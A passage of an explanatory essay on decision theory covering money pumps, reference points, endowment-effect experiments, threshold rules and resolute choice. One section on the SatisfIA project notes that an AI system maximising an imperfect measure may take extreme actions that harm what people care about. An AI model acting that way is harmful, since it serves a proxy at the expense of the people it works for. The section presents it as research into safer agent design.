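People can also exploit their own expectations without any seller. Suppose Nora plans to spend her savings equally over two years. Spending an extra dollar this year would be a pleasant surprise, and the news that she will have a dollar less next year may hurt less because next year is far away. With her λ of 3, she breaks the plan if news about next year weighs less than a third as much as a surprise this year. Kőszegi and Rabin show that such a person may overspend early in life compared with the best plan she could commit to.

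Choosing her expectations therefore protects Nora from some losses, but she may miss gains or pay premiums or fees. If the feelings she avoids are as bad as she thinks, the expensive insurance is worth buying. But Kőszegi and Rabin suggest that people may give too much weight to gains and losses, because they underestimate how quickly they will get used to them and overlook how the results of separate decisions cancel out. If Nora makes this mistake, the insurance can harm her, because she is paying to avoid a disappointment that would soon fade.

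### Testing whether expectations are the reference point

This matters in practice only if people's expectations set their reference points. One test uses the endowment effect. An experimenter gives each participant a mug and tells them how likely they are to be allowed to swap it for a pen at the end of the session. Participants with a high chance of swapping have less reason to expect to keep the mug, so they should be more willing to swap if the reference point is what they expect, whereas the chance should make no difference if it is what they own.

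Experimental tests of the theory have produced conflicting results. Heffetz (2018) reviews the main experiments in *Are Reference Points Merely Lagged Beliefs Over Probabilities?*. Ericson and Fuster (2011) reported results that supported the theory. Heffetz and List (2014), in *Is the Endowment Effect an Expectations Effect?*, used a theoretically equivalent set-up and found that merely assigning a good to someone could affect her choice, while her expectations played no large role. In an earlier working paper, *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?*, they treated a mug and a pen identically except for how likely people were to end up with each, and found no evidence that expectations alone could produce any of the endowment effect.

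*Randomizing Endowments* (2014) reports market experiments in which people faced some chance of being forced to exchange their good. According to the theory, they should become more willing to trade as a forced exchange becomes more likely, because they count less on keeping what they have. The results uniformly rejected this prediction.

Other experiments concern effort. Abeler and colleagues asked people to do a tedious counting task without knowing whether they would receive their earnings from it or a fixed sum. People worked longer when the fixed sum was larger, as they would if they were trying to earn as much as that sum. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics*, repeated 18 experiments, including this one and Ericson and Fuster's. Eleven replications found a significant effect in the original direction, and effects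 across all 18 averaged 66% of their original size. Heffetz describes the replication of the effort result as weak, despite its much larger sample, and notes that Gneezy and colleagues later found that the result did not easily generalise.

Some of these tests are less decisive than they look, because the theory's prediction depends on which plan people follow. If people always follow their preferred plan and have Nora's η and λ, Heffetz's analysis implies that the endowment effect should stay the same until the chance of being allowed to swap exceeds about 83%. Comparing a 10% chance with a 50% chance would then show no difference even if the theory were true.

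The experimenters may also have failed to change what people really expected. Daniel Kahneman wrote in a 2010 email that one set of instructions was "almost ridiculously complicated", and doubted that any psychologist would consider it a good way to manipulate expectations. His remark led Heffetz to suggest that a belief has to sink in before it becomes a reference point, and that knowing the odds for a few minutes may not be enough.

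Heffetz tested this by having people take part in repeated demonstrations of the odds instead of only reading about them. In two experiments on the endowment effect, with 480 participants in total, their behaviour moved towards the theory's predictions. In two experiments on effort, with 127 and 120 participants, it did not move significantly, even though he strengthened the demonstration for the second.

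If he is right about the endowment effect, Nora's shop has an advantage over most experimenters, because a regular customer has seen the sales come and go for months and her expectations have had time to sink in. But none of these experiments offered people a good for more than it was worth to them, so the experiments tested the assumption behind the sales scheme and not the overpayment itself.

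## Theory: moving thresholds redescribed as preferences over histories

Dana, Mira and Nora each end up with what they started with, minus some money. But a defender could deny that they are back where they started. If Dana cares about what she had before, what she expected or what other people have, $100 after having $120 is a different outcome from $100 after having $80. She can like one and dislike the other without contradicting herself, and trades that take her from one to the other do not return her to where she started.

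### Adding the reference point to the outcome

Instead of a separate ranking for every reference point, the defence uses one ranking of pairs (x, r), where x is what the agent has and r is her reference point when she has it. Preferring x to y at reference point r becomes preferring (x, r) to (y, r). Dana then prefers

(cash, 0) to (ticket, 0)
(ticket, 200) to (cash, 200)

These are four different outcomes, so the two preferences can't conflict. If we can compare her values across reference points, she ranks (cash, 0) first, then (ticket, 0), (ticket, 200) and (cash, 200), and the ranking has no loop. If more of the past matters to her, r can stand for her whole history.

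Economists' models of habit formation turn this idea into a theory of choice over time. A person ranks whole paths of consumption by

U = Σ δᵗ · u(c(t), h(t))

Here c is consumption, h is the level she is used to, and δ is the weight she gives to later periods. In each period, h moves part or all of the way to her latest consumption, much as Mira's threshold moved towards her latest result. U depends on how she reached a bundle as well as on the bundle itself, whereas Munro and Sugden's long-run ranking V depends only on the bundle.

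Suppose a woman spends her whole income each year, and her satisfaction is this year's income minus half of last year's. Then $100 after $120 is worth 40 to her, and $100 after $80 is worth 60. If she earned $100 last year and weighs both coming years equally, she prefers $100 followed by $115, which is worth 50 + 65, to $120 followed by $100, which is worth 70 + 40. She gives up $5 of total income because a high income in the first year would raise her standard for the second.

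Her plans are consistent over time. Once the first year is over, nothing she does can change how satisfying it was, so she still ranks the remaining options as she did at the start. If she knows what a trader will offer, he cannot lead her step by step along a path that she ranks below refusing all his offers.

### The emptiness objection

Redescription can also remove a loop in preferences held at a single moment. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, retells the philosopher John Broome's story of Maurice. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could go mountaineering. The loop disappears if staying at home as a coward and staying at home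 without cowardice count as different outcomes, which seems a fair account of what Maurice wants.

Filipović then introduces Herb, who buys shares only for their returns. Herb prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, only because he has different feelings about each pairing. He too can remove his loop, by treating "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" as different options. Alex could do the same with his computers. If anyone can remove any loop this way, no preferences would violate the requirement to be coherent.

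Amos Tversky warned of this problem in 1975, writing that, without constraints, "the consequences can always be interpreted so as to satisfy the axioms". Baccelli and Mongin (2021) quote him in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* and add that a redescribed preference often satisfies an axiom only because the axiom no longer applies to it. Dana's pairs have this weakness. Her preferences at a reference point of zero don't limit what she may prefer at $200, so the opposite preferences would have been just as coherent.

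They also complain that people tend to redescribe only the outcomes that cause trouble. For example, someone might say that winning nothing is worse if it comes with regret at having turned down a sure prize. But then taking the sure prize should also come with regret when the gamble would have paid more. Similarly, if Mira says that her history matters, the fees she has paid are part of that history.

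Baccelli and Mongin therefore judge a redescription by what happens when someone develops it into a full theory. Habit formation does better by this standard than Dana's pairs, because h follows a stated rule and a person's choices in one year limit what she can coherently choose in another. In a response to Baccelli and Mongin, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz similarly suggests keeping the simple rule of maximising expected utility and constraining the utility function.

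### Which differences may count

Broome answers the emptiness problem by counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice may be such a difference, but Herb's pairings are not.

Under this rule, a change of threshold alone does not make an outcome different, so Mira's $100 item is the same outcome as before if only the number she compares it with has changed. If her rivals have moved ahead, however, she may lose customers to them, which is a reason to see her position as worse. Nora's disappointment is harder to classify because it is a real difference in how her day goes.

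Filipović illustrates the difficulty with a version of Maurice who would feel silly turning down a mountain trip and then watching a mountain documentary at home. If feeling silly counts, it's unclear why Herb's dislike of certain pairings shouldn't. If it doesn't, it's unclear why Maurice should care about a standard of rationality that ignores something that matters to him.

Broome's rule also conflicts with a popular view of rationality. *Can a Humean be moderate?* (Broome, 1993) describes Humeans as believing that no single preference can be irrational, and moderate Humeans as adding that some patterns of preferences are. Broome argues that the moderate position is unstable, because no pattern is irrational if redescription is unlimited, while limiting redescription means that rationality forbids some single preferences.

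James Dreier tried to find the limits in the agent's own preferences. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) quotes the question Dreier would ask Maurice, whether he prefers the mountains because he cares how that choice relates to staying at home. If Maurice just hadn't noticed that his preferences form a loop, they are irrational. Otherwise, he must also be consistent in comparisons he could never face as real choices, such as between mountaineering and staying at home without being a coward.

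Similarly, Mira may mind being behind her rivals, or she may use their results only to judge whether her own item is good enough. In the second case, the change in her threshold explains why she trades but does not add to the outcomes she cares about.

Filipović objects that Dreier's test is too permissive, because Herb could have all the hypothetical preferences it requires. Mamou objects that people might have to make a great many hypothetical comparisons before they could call themselves rational. He thinks instead that decision theory assumes a description that already includes everything the agent cares about. Maurice may use the coarse description or the fine one, but he cannot claim that both are complete. By this standard, if Dana says at the outset that only her final wealth matters, she can't appeal to her history after losing money. But as Filipović points out, Herb can still include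 the pairings in his description from the start.

### Good reasons to favour what already exists

Some preferences that depend on the starting point may be reasonable. *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel 2015) relies on G. A. Cohen's principle that we have reason to preserve existing valuable things, even if we could replace them with something equally good or better. The biblical Job loses his children and later has ten more, but he still has reason to wish that the first ones had lived, however good his new family is. On this principle, someone can prefer x to y when x exists, and y to x when y exists, without being inconsistent.

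Nebel doesn't think that an option's being the status quo is in itself a reason to prefer it. He imagines a genie who could switch Britain to driving on the right at no cost, and notes that many people would see no reason for Parliament to prefer the left. But he argues that anyone who judges preferences only by the agent's other preferences has no good grounds for calling status quo bias irrational. Better information often wouldn't remove the bias, and the complaint that it is arbitrary assumes that some things give us reasons regardless of what we want. Nebel also agrees with Broome that finer descriptions need limits, since we could otherwise use outcomes such as "candy when we have candy" to excuse almost any effect of a choice's wording.

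This defence fits the owner of a family home better than it fits Mira, because she is indifferent between one $120 item and another. The preferences it supports also lead people to keep what they have, which tends to block a cycle of trades, whereas Mira's moving threshold leads her to give things up.

Nebel is more sceptical about preferences that adapt to what a person can get. He discusses Erin, who fails as a dancer, becomes a painter and comes to prefer painting. The change may spare her frustration, but the benefits of preferring painting don't show that painting is the better life for her. Similarly, the house seller who lowers his aspiration level to $11,000 may feel happier about the sale, but this doesn't make $11,000 a good price.

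### Taking money from someone with coherent preferences

A trader can still profit from someone whose preferences are described more finely. Filipović shows this with Maurice, whose redescribed preferences contain no loop. Suppose he has a mountaineering trip booked. He pays a trader a little to change it to Rome, and a little more to cancel Rome and stay at home. The trader then offers him the mountaineering trip again. Staying at home would now be cowardly, so Maurice pays to go and ends up with his original trip and less money.

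Broome replied that the last offer changed what Maurice already had, since he could no longer stay at home without being a coward. He compared this to stealing Maurice's shirt and selling it back to him, which would prove nothing about whether Maurice was rational. In *The Problem of Reindividuation and Money-Pump Arguments*, Filipović (2023) disagrees, because the trader doesn't know anything that Maurice doesn't. Filipović concludes from this that Humeans who accept Mamou's solution must either accept Broome's conclusions or lose money pumps as a way of justifying the axioms of decision theory.

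If Mira really minds being behind, the trader harms her by reporting that her rivals are at $120, before she has paid him anything. She then pays $5 for relief from a problem he created. Her choices may therefore be consistent, though they still leave her poorer.

### The package test

Suppose a man rents a dinner jacket every summer for a wedding where all the other guests will wear one. He returns it the next day, so each year he ends up with the same wardrobe and less money. Nobody would call this a money pump, because he would have agreed to the whole arrangement in advance.

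This suggests that we can tell the cases apart by describing the full series of trades to the agent, including every fee and every change of reference point, and asking whether she would choose it as a package over making no trades. If she would, the fees buy something she values. If she wouldn't, but still accepts each trade as it is offered, her individual choices conflict with her own ranking of histories.

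Gustafsson's conditions for a convincing money pump support this test. He defines a final outcome as a description of the world that includes everything the agent cares about. He also requires that the agent know the whole set-up in advance, since losing money to someone who knows more is not necessarily irrational. So if Mira refuses the single trades too once she learns how the trader times his reports, the problem was her lack of information rather than her preferences.

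Dana can fail the test even if she cares about how she feels between trades. Suppose she has a ticket for a draw two months away. Her reference point will be zero in the first month and $200 in the second, and each month she gets the satisfaction her value function assigns to what she holds. She counts each fee as a separate loss, so each dollar in fees lowers her satisfaction by 2.

| Plan | First month | Second month | Fees | Total |
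|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the ticket | 7.07 | −14.14 | 0 | −7.07 |
| Swap for cash and back, $1 each time | 10.00 | −14.14 | −4.00 | −8.14 |
| Swap for cash and back, 50 cents each time | 10.00 | −14.14 | −2.83 | −6.97 |

At a dollar each, both swaps look worthwhile on their own, since the first improves her month by 2.93, the second by 5.86, and each fee subtracts only 2. But the two together are worse than keeping the ticket, because the second swap only gives her what she would have had anyway. At 50 cents each, the package is slightly better than keeping the ticket, so the fees buy her a month with the cash when she prefers it. If the swaps took ten minutes and she cared only about her final payoff, she would refuse the package at any fee.

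Nora would also refuse the package, since she isn't attached to shoes she expects to sell. The mug buyer with λ = 0.8 enjoys swapping for its own sake, so she might accept it, as people pay for a carousel ride. Herb wants only high returns, so he would refuse to pay fees to end up with the shares he already had. We can therefore catch him with this test without deciding which feelings are rational.

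The test has limits. If Dana would accept the package when her reference point is zero but refuse it when her reference point is $200, she lacks the settled ranking of histories that the defence needs. She may also predict her future feelings badly. Or she could redescribe her outcomes again and claim that a trade offered alone differs from the same trade in a package. We could then ask whether she would choose to have the trader lead her through the cycle one offer at a time. If she says yes, we cannot use the test to fault her.

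### Inconsistent agents that keep their money

An agent doesn't need coherent preferences to be safe from money pumps. In *On money pumps*, Cubitt and Sugden (2001) formally defined invulnerability to money pumps and a requirement they call maximal opportunism. They showed that behaviour can meet both while violating all the standard consistency conditions. They added two conditions to maximal opportunism to derive choices that follow a single ranking and satisfy the sure-thing principle. This principle requires that a choice between two gambles not depend on what they pay in cases where both pay the same.

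An inconsistent agent might protect itself with a simple rule. Suppose Alex still has his cyclic preferences but never pays for a computer he has already given up. He trades his C for a B and the B for an A, then refuses to buy back a C. He keeps the A and $98.

Filipović describes another way to avoid a money pump, in which Herb finds all three shares acceptable, takes the first one offered and stops. This wouldn't protect Mira, because her threshold moves.

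### Whether money pumps assume agents without memory

Alex's rule depends on remembering what he has owned, and some critics complain that money-pump arguments rule this out. Gustafsson considers an agent who looks at every possible ending before the first trade but plans afresh at each step. Suppose Alex does this and only the last trade costs a dollar. At first, he rules out paying for a C, since he could keep the one he has for free. After two trades, he can no longer have a C for free, so he must choose between keeping the A and paying a dollar for a C, and he pays.

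Alex would have stopped at the A if he had still compared the C with the free one. Gustafsson's pumps for more far-sighted agents rely on the assumption that such comparisons are irrelevant, because whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. The critics think this amounts to assuming that agents have no memory.

A defender can reply that agents may remember everything, as long as the outcome includes whatever they care about in the past. If Alex hates paying for something he could have had for free, getting C with that regret is a different outcome from getting C without it. If he has no such regret and refuses only because he planned to, he is being resolute, and the dispute is the same as the one about Ulysses.

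Some philosophers have tried to avoid these objections with a money pump whose offers all come at once, so the agent has no earlier trades to remember. Levy (2014) argues in *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic* that parallel objections apply to this version, because an agent can still avoid exploitation without correcting the underlying irrationality.

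## Theory: thresholds fixed in advance and what they cost

Mira lost $4 a round because her threshold followed whatever the trader told her about her rivals. Suppose she now fixes it at $110 and ignores his reports. Her own item, worth $100, is below the threshold, so she pays $5 to swap it for his $120 item, as before. But when he offers her a dollar to swap back, she refuses, because her old item is still below $110. She keeps the better item and ends up $15 better off.

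The trader can still offer her a dollar to swap it for an item worth exactly $110. Both items are good enough, so she takes the dollar and gives up $10 of value. If she had started with a $300 item, the same offer would have cost her a net $189. He can make this trade only once, because she will not pay to get the better item back and nobody can trade her down any further.

Since Mira never goes back below a fixed threshold, she pays at most one fee, no matter how many offers she gets. Her total loss cannot exceed that fee plus the value of what she started with.

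This limit applies only to trades whose outcomes are certain. Suppose Mira has no item, still ignores fees, and can buy $5 tickets with a one-in-1,000 chance of winning a $110 item. Some chance of reaching her threshold is better than none, so she buys a ticket. If it loses, she is $5 poorer but otherwise back where she started, so she buys another. On average she spends $5,000 before she wins. This is a money pump, except that she may win, and it works even though her threshold never moves.

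### The price of ignoring news

Even without gambles, a threshold fixed in advance may turn out much too high or too low. Suppose the best option available is worth $60, $120 or $300, and anyone who rejects everything gets nothing. Ines accepts anything worth at least $100, whatever she learns. Raj accepts anything worth at least 80% of the best option he knows of.

| Best option | Least that Ines may get | Least that Raj may get | Least that Raj may get if a trader hides everything above $60 |
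|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $0 | $48 | $48 |
| $120 | $100 | $96 | $48 |
| $300 | $100 | $240 | $48 |

If the three cases are equally likely and nobody hides anything, Ines gets about $67 on average and Raj gets $128. But a trader who hides the better options can get Raj to settle for $48 in every case, while Ines refuses. Refusing earns her nothing in itself, but a trader who wants to do business with her has to offer something worth $100. If he has nothing worth more than $60, they don't trade and neither gains anything.

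Raj could protect himself a little by adding a floor of $50, so that his threshold is $50 or 80% of the best known option, whichever is higher. He would then get at least $50, $96 or $240, depending on the case, and at least $50 if the trader hides the better options. If he raised the floor above $60, he could end up with nothing in the poorest case.

Brüstle, Cohen and Leonardi (2026), in *Prophet Inequality with Conservative Prediction*, studied a similar combination. Their agent receives a series of independent offers, knows the odds for each, and must take or refuse each one on the spot. If she sets her threshold at half the average value of the best offer, she gets on average at least half of what someone who foresaw every offer would get. No policy can guarantee a larger share without further information.

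Brüstle and colleagues then give her a prediction of the best offer. She uses the higher of the prediction and a suitable floor, and doesn't need to know how accurate the prediction is. As long as the prediction is never too high, her guarantee rises from a half with a worthless prediction to three quarters with a perfect one.

A trader who hides good options makes predictions too low, so the floor limits the damage. A trader who exaggerates is more dangerous, because an inflated threshold can make the agent refuse everything. Brüstle and colleagues prove that if predictions can be too high by any amount, the share the agent can guarantee when predictions are right and the share she can guarantee when they are wrong add up to at most 1. If she keeps her guarantee of a half against exaggeration, accurate predictions therefore can't raise her guarantee above a half.

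In *Pareto-Optimality, Smoothness, and Stochasticity in Learning-Augmented One-Max-Search*, Benomar, Croissant and colleagues (2025) consider a seller who knows the range of possible prices but not their odds, and who can always get the lowest price at the end. If prices run from $60 to $300, her best fixed threshold is about $134, which guarantees her about 45% of the best price. She may accept $134 just before someone offers $300, or refuse an offer just below $134 and end up with $60.

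If she has a prediction of the best price, she can do better when it is right by accepting a worse result when it is wrong. One rule that meets Benomar and colleagues' conditions for the best possible trade-off is to demand 80% of the predicted price, but never less than $75. This guarantees her 80% of the best price if the prediction is right and 25% if it is wrong. Demanding the full predicted price would be riskier, because if the prediction were a dollar too high, she would refuse every offer and end up with $60. Benomar and colleagues call this weakness brittleness and design thresholds whose results get worse only gradually as the error grows.

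### When the odds are known

A seller loses nothing by ignoring earlier offers if they don't help predict later ones. Simon's house seller, whose offers were equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000, worked out a falling acceptance price for his three days. That schedule gets him $16,667 on average, while someone who knew all three offers in advance would average $17,000. If he had to use the same threshold every day, even the last, the best threshold would be $15,000. He would then average only about $15,889, partly because he would sometimes fail to sell.

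This seller learns nothing new from earlier offers, so his loss comes from ignoring the date. *Prophet Inequality on I.I.D. Distributions* (2022) shows that when offers are independent and come from the same distribution, a single threshold can guarantee at most about 63% of what someone with perfect foresight would get. According to *Mean-only Prophet Inequalities* (2026), a schedule of thresholds set in advance can guarantee about 75%, or about 74% if it is based only on the average value of the best offer.

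An agent who knows the odds can also avoid a threshold that is far too high or too low. *Optimal ambition in business, politics and life* (2025) models agents who keep trying new strategies until one satisfies them. Agents who are always satisfied keep the first strategy they try, and agents who are never satisfied pick a new one at random every time, so both earn the average reward. The best threshold lies above the average reward, but not so far that the agent never stops searching.

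Ines, by contrast, can learn a lot about the other offers from a single one. If she sees something worth $200, the best option must be worth $300, and she loses by keeping her threshold at $100.

### Fixed rules and free revision

Ines's threshold is a fixed number, while Raj uses a fixed rule to set his threshold from the evidence. Other people choose whatever threshold seems right at the moment. They have no plan to keep to, so they depend on foresight to protect them from a money pump.

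But a fixed rule does not always prevent cycles. Mira always adopted the last figure she heard, which was also a fixed rule, and Raj's rule has the same weakness if it counts only what is on offer now. Suppose Raj owns a $100 item, and a trader announces that a $150 one will go on sale tomorrow. Raj's threshold rises to $120, so he pays $5 to swap his item for a $120 one. The trader then withdraws the $150 item, Raj's threshold falls to $96, and he accepts $1 to swap back to the $100 item. If he instead counted the best option he had ever seen, his threshold could not fall and the cycle would stop. But seeing a rare $300 item just once would then make him permanently refuse everything below $240.

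A coherent rule prescribes what the agent would have chosen in advance for each possible piece of evidence. Someone who maximises expected value and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, meets this condition. *Ambiguous Persuasion* (2020) explains that it makes no difference whether she chooses a complete plan beforehand or decides once the evidence arrives. This holds even when somebody else designs the evidence to influence her, a situation economists call Bayesian persuasion.

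For example, a dealer offers Vera an item worth $60. She would normally look elsewhere, because she is equally likely to find one worth $40 or $100, an average of $70. The dealer therefore commissions a market survey and tells her exactly how it works. The survey always reports a poor market if the other items are worth $40, and does so half the time if they are worth $100.

After a report of a poor market, there is still a one-in-three chance that the other items are worth $100. Looking elsewhere is worth $60 on average, so Vera is willing to buy from the dealer. He makes a sale 75% of the time, although the market is poor only half the time. Vera averages $70, the same as without the survey, but with an honest survey she would average $80.

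Vera is coherent, but the dealer still manipulates her through the evidence she sees. She passes up a gain she would have taken with honest evidence, but on average she does no worse than if she had ignored the survey. Raj has less protection because he assumes that the options he can see are the only ones, whereas Vera takes account of how the dealer selects what she sees.

### Targets that move but depend on a fixed one

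SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, uses fixed rules of this kind to design AI agents that do not maximise anything. The user gives the agent a range of acceptable results, called an aspiration, such as warming of between zero and two degrees without a fall in global GDP. The project avoids maximisation because a system told to maximise an imperfect measure may take extreme actions that raise the measure but harm what people care about. Unlike a satisficer, which still treats more as better but stops at some point, a SatisfIA agent has no preference for more.

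Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) show in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* how such an agent can change its target at every step and still meet the original one on average. In the simplest version, the original target is a single number.

Suppose an AI system runs a market stall for a weekend, and the owner wants average takings of $50. The system chooses a pitch on Saturday and a price on Sunday, when it also learns the weather.

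| Pitch | Possible takings, depending on the price | Range of average takings |
|---|---|---|
| Park | $40 or $100 if it is sunny, $0 or $40 if it rains (equally likely) | $20 to $70 |
| Station | $60 or $90 in any weather | $60 to $90 |
| None (stay at home) | $0 | $0 |

The system proceeds as follows:

1. It works backward from Sunday to find the range of average takings for each pitch. For the park, the lowest average is half of $40 plus half of $0, and the highest is half of $100 plus half of $40.
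2. It gives each pitch a target as close to $50 as the range allows, which means $50 for the park, $60 for the station and $0 for staying at home.
3. It chooses a pitch, or picks at random between several, so that the targets average $50. It could go to the park, or it could go to the station with a probability of 5/6 and otherwise stay at home.
4. Suppose it goes to the park. The $50 target lies 60% of the way from $20 to $70, so once the system knows the weather, it sets a new target 60% of the way along the new range. This is $76 if it is sunny and $24 if it rains.
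5. It chooses the price with the higher takings 60% of the time, which meets either target on average.

Aspiration propagation means passing the target from one step to the next, and rescaling means adjusting it to the new range, as in step 4. The two new targets average $50, so the system still meets the owner's request. If it had kept the target at $50 regardless of the weather, it could have made at most $40 in the rain and averaged only $45.

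Dima and colleagues prove that the expected total meets the original target whenever that target is feasible. Their general version handles several measures at once, such as the number of apples and oranges bought and their cost. The user specifies a set of acceptable averages. At each step, the agent shifts this set and, if necessary, shrinks it to fit what is still possible. Because the set can shrink, an agent that starts by wanting "at least $50" may later exclude the highest totals, so it avoids maximising in more situations than a satisficer would.

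The guarantee covers only the average. At the park, the stall averages $50 a weekend, but it takes $100 on 30% of weekends, $40 on 50% and nothing on 20%. The proof also requires a finite number of situations, no way of returning to an earlier one, and correct probabilities. If it actually rains 80% of the time, the average drops to $34.40, and if a rival could make it rain every weekend, it would drop to $24.

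An agent can be money-pumped without breaking the rule against returning to an earlier situation, since it can count having less money as a different situation. The agent can still meet any feasible target despite the trader if it models his offers correctly and counts his fees in its total. But the owner misses out on gains with this design. Her stall could have averaged $90 at the station, $40 more than the $50 she asked for. A system that aims for exactly $50 has no reason to keep the excess, so a customer who knows this may get the goods cheaply.

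### Why a later self would keep the threshold

The stall's program stores its current target and has no other preference that might lead it to change that target. A person who fixes her threshold at $110 may later stop caring about it. According to Rabinowicz in *Money Pump with Foresight*, a resolute chooser cannot be exploited, but this doesn't explain why she would stay resolute.

In a repeating cycle, Mira needs foresight more than resolve. Like Dana, she will refuse to swap back for a dollar if she knows that she would soon pay $5 to undo it, because whatever her threshold is at the time, she would rather have the same item and $4 more. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) treats avoiding money pumps as one of the goals that a person's present and later selves can agree on. It also quotes McClennen, who sees resolute choice as a cooperative arrangement between those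 selves, but it questions whether people are psychologically capable of this.

Cooperation is harder to justify in the last round. If no more offers are coming and Mira now has a threshold of $90, swapping back earns her a dollar and refusing gets her nothing she cares about, so her only reason to refuse is that she planned to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dynamic choice describes Michael Bratman's view that a rational person has some reason to keep to a plan as long as nothing is wrong with it, and should consider whether she will regret abandoning it.

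Bratman's view, applied to thresholds, distinguishes news that casts doubt on a threshold from news that doesn't. Hearing that her rivals have fallen to $90 doesn't give Mira a reason to think $110 was a mistake, because she can still have the $120 item. But if Ines learns that nothing on the market is worth more than $60, something is wrong with her plan to hold out for $100. The house seller's case is harder because a month of poor offers could be bad luck or a sign that prices have fallen, and he may regret either selling for $11,000 or holding out.

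A threshold can also be useful because other people expect you to keep to it. The trader brings out a $100 item for Ines only if he expects her to refuse anything less. If his best item is worth $60 and he makes it his final offer, keeping to her threshold costs her $60. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also discusses, has the same structure. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin will make you ill for a day, and you don't have to drink it to keep the money. By the afternoon you have no reason to drink it, and if you realise this beforehand, you may be unable to form the intention.

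Gauthier and McClennen hold that you should drink the toxin, because people who reason this way do better than those who don't. By the same reasoning, Ines should refuse the $60. Many people find it absurd to drink the toxin for nothing. If Ines agrees with them, she will take the $60, and a trader who knows this has no reason to offer her anything better.

Outside enforcement avoids this dispute. The Stanford entry's examples include a promise to a friend and a retirement scheme with a penalty for early withdrawal. Mira could leave her item with a broker told to refuse anything below $110, or agree to forfeit money if she breaks her rule. A forfeit of $2 is enough to stop her swapping back for a dollar.

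A small forfeit can prevent the cycle, but holding the house seller to his original price would take a much larger one. If he now thinks that waiting is worth $10,000, selling for $11,000 makes him $1,000 better off, so only a forfeit of more than $1,000 would stop him. If prices had really fallen and he was right to sell, that forfeit would make him either pass up the gain or lose some of it.

Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that people need to stick to an exact plan. In their example, someone with a memo to write is browsing the web. One more second never makes a difference, but she has to stop in time to finish the memo, and she can do that without planning when to stop. Mira could likewise let her threshold move, provided that she stops paying before she has lost too much. If she never paid the trader more than $20 in total, he could take her round the cycle four times and make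 $16. The same limit would stop her after four of the $5 tickets, which a fixed threshold would not do. But it wouldn't stop her from swapping a $300 item for a $110 one and a dollar, because she receives the money in that trade.

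## Laboratory experiments on trading goods

To lead someone round a cycle, a trader first has to get her to part with something she owns. Knetsch (1989), in *The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves*, tested how willing people are to do this. He gave 76 students a coffee mug and 87 others a bar of chocolate, and soon afterwards offered each the other item in exchange. Only 11% of the mug owners and 10% of the chocolate owners swapped. Another 55 students, who owned neither, chose one, and 56% took the mug.

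If ownership had made no difference, about 82 of the 163 owners would have swapped. About 17 did, so about 65 people kept an item they probably would not have chosen if they had owned neither.

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, measured the same reluctance in dollars. They gave mugs to 22 of 44 students at random and ran four markets in a row. About 11 mugs should have changed hands in each market, but only 4, 1, 2 and 2 did. The median owner wanted $5.25 for a mug, while the median buyer would pay between $2.25 and $2.75. The students traded about as often as theory predicts when the goods were tokens with a fixed cash value, so they had no trouble with the market itself.

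In another of their experiments, some students chose between receiving a mug and receiving various sums of money. Like the owners, they would end up with either a mug or some cash. The median owner wanted $7.12 to give up the mug, the median chooser wanted $3.12 instead of a mug, and the median buyer would pay $2.87 for one. Most of the gap between owners and buyers therefore came from reluctance to give up the mug, rather than reluctance to spend money.

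### A barrier at the first trade

This reluctance to trade makes a money pump hard to start. About nine in ten of Knetsch's students refused an even swap, and to profit, a trader would have to charge a fee as well. If he sold a mug for $2.75 and bought it back for $5.25, he would lose $2.50 a round. The mug buyer with λ = 2, whose loss aversion blocks any such cycle, asks 2.25 times what she would pay. In the four markets, the median selling price was between 1.9 and 2.3 times the median buying price.

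People don't seem to need foresight to be protected from money pumps. Munro and Sugden cite an experiment by Loewenstein and Adler in which people often failed to predict how owning something would change their preferences. Someone who can't foresee such a change can't plan around it, but she may still turn down the first trade because she likes what she has.

This protection also makes her forgo gains from trade. In each mug market, the students made seven to ten fewer sales than their tastes should have produced. As with Nora's insurance, whether this harmed the owners depends on how long they would have missed their mugs.

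### Does the reluctance survive better procedures and experience?

Plott and Zeiler (2005), in *Asymmetries in Exchange Behavior Incorrectly Interpreted as Evidence of Prospect Theory*, doubt that loss aversion explains Knetsch's result. A student who receives a mug from an experimenter may take the gift as a hint that the mug is the better item. When Plott and Zeiler changed the procedure to remove such influences, people no longer favoured what they had. The reluctance to trade returned under the usual procedure. If Plott and Zeiler are right, a trader might overcome this reluctance just by presenting his offers differently.

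Experience may weaken the barrier too. In a field experiment by John List at a sportscard market, the gap between buying and selling prices was smallest among the people who had traded most (described in Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007, *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*). In *The Market*, List and Millimet used data from more than 800 people and found that market experience made people's preferences more consistent.

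Some of the evidence from repeated auctions that people learn to correct their mistakes is weaker than it looks. In a typical auction, the highest bidder buys at the second-highest bid. With ten bidders, that price is above what most of them offered, so if people drift towards prices they have seen, most will raise their bids. When they are selling, the price is the second-lowest ask, so the same drift leads most to lower their asks. The gap between bids and asks then narrows even though nobody has corrected a mistake.

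Loomes and colleagues report that Knetsch, Tang and Thaler found a pattern that fits this explanation. In repeated second-price auctions for mugs, buying prices rose and selling prices fell. In ninth-price auctions, where the market price is below most bids and above most asking prices, buying prices fell and selling prices rose.

Losing the reluctance to trade does not necessarily make someone vulnerable to a money pump, since a trader can at best break even against the mug buyer with λ = 1. She could be exploited if her preferences were also inconsistent in some other way.

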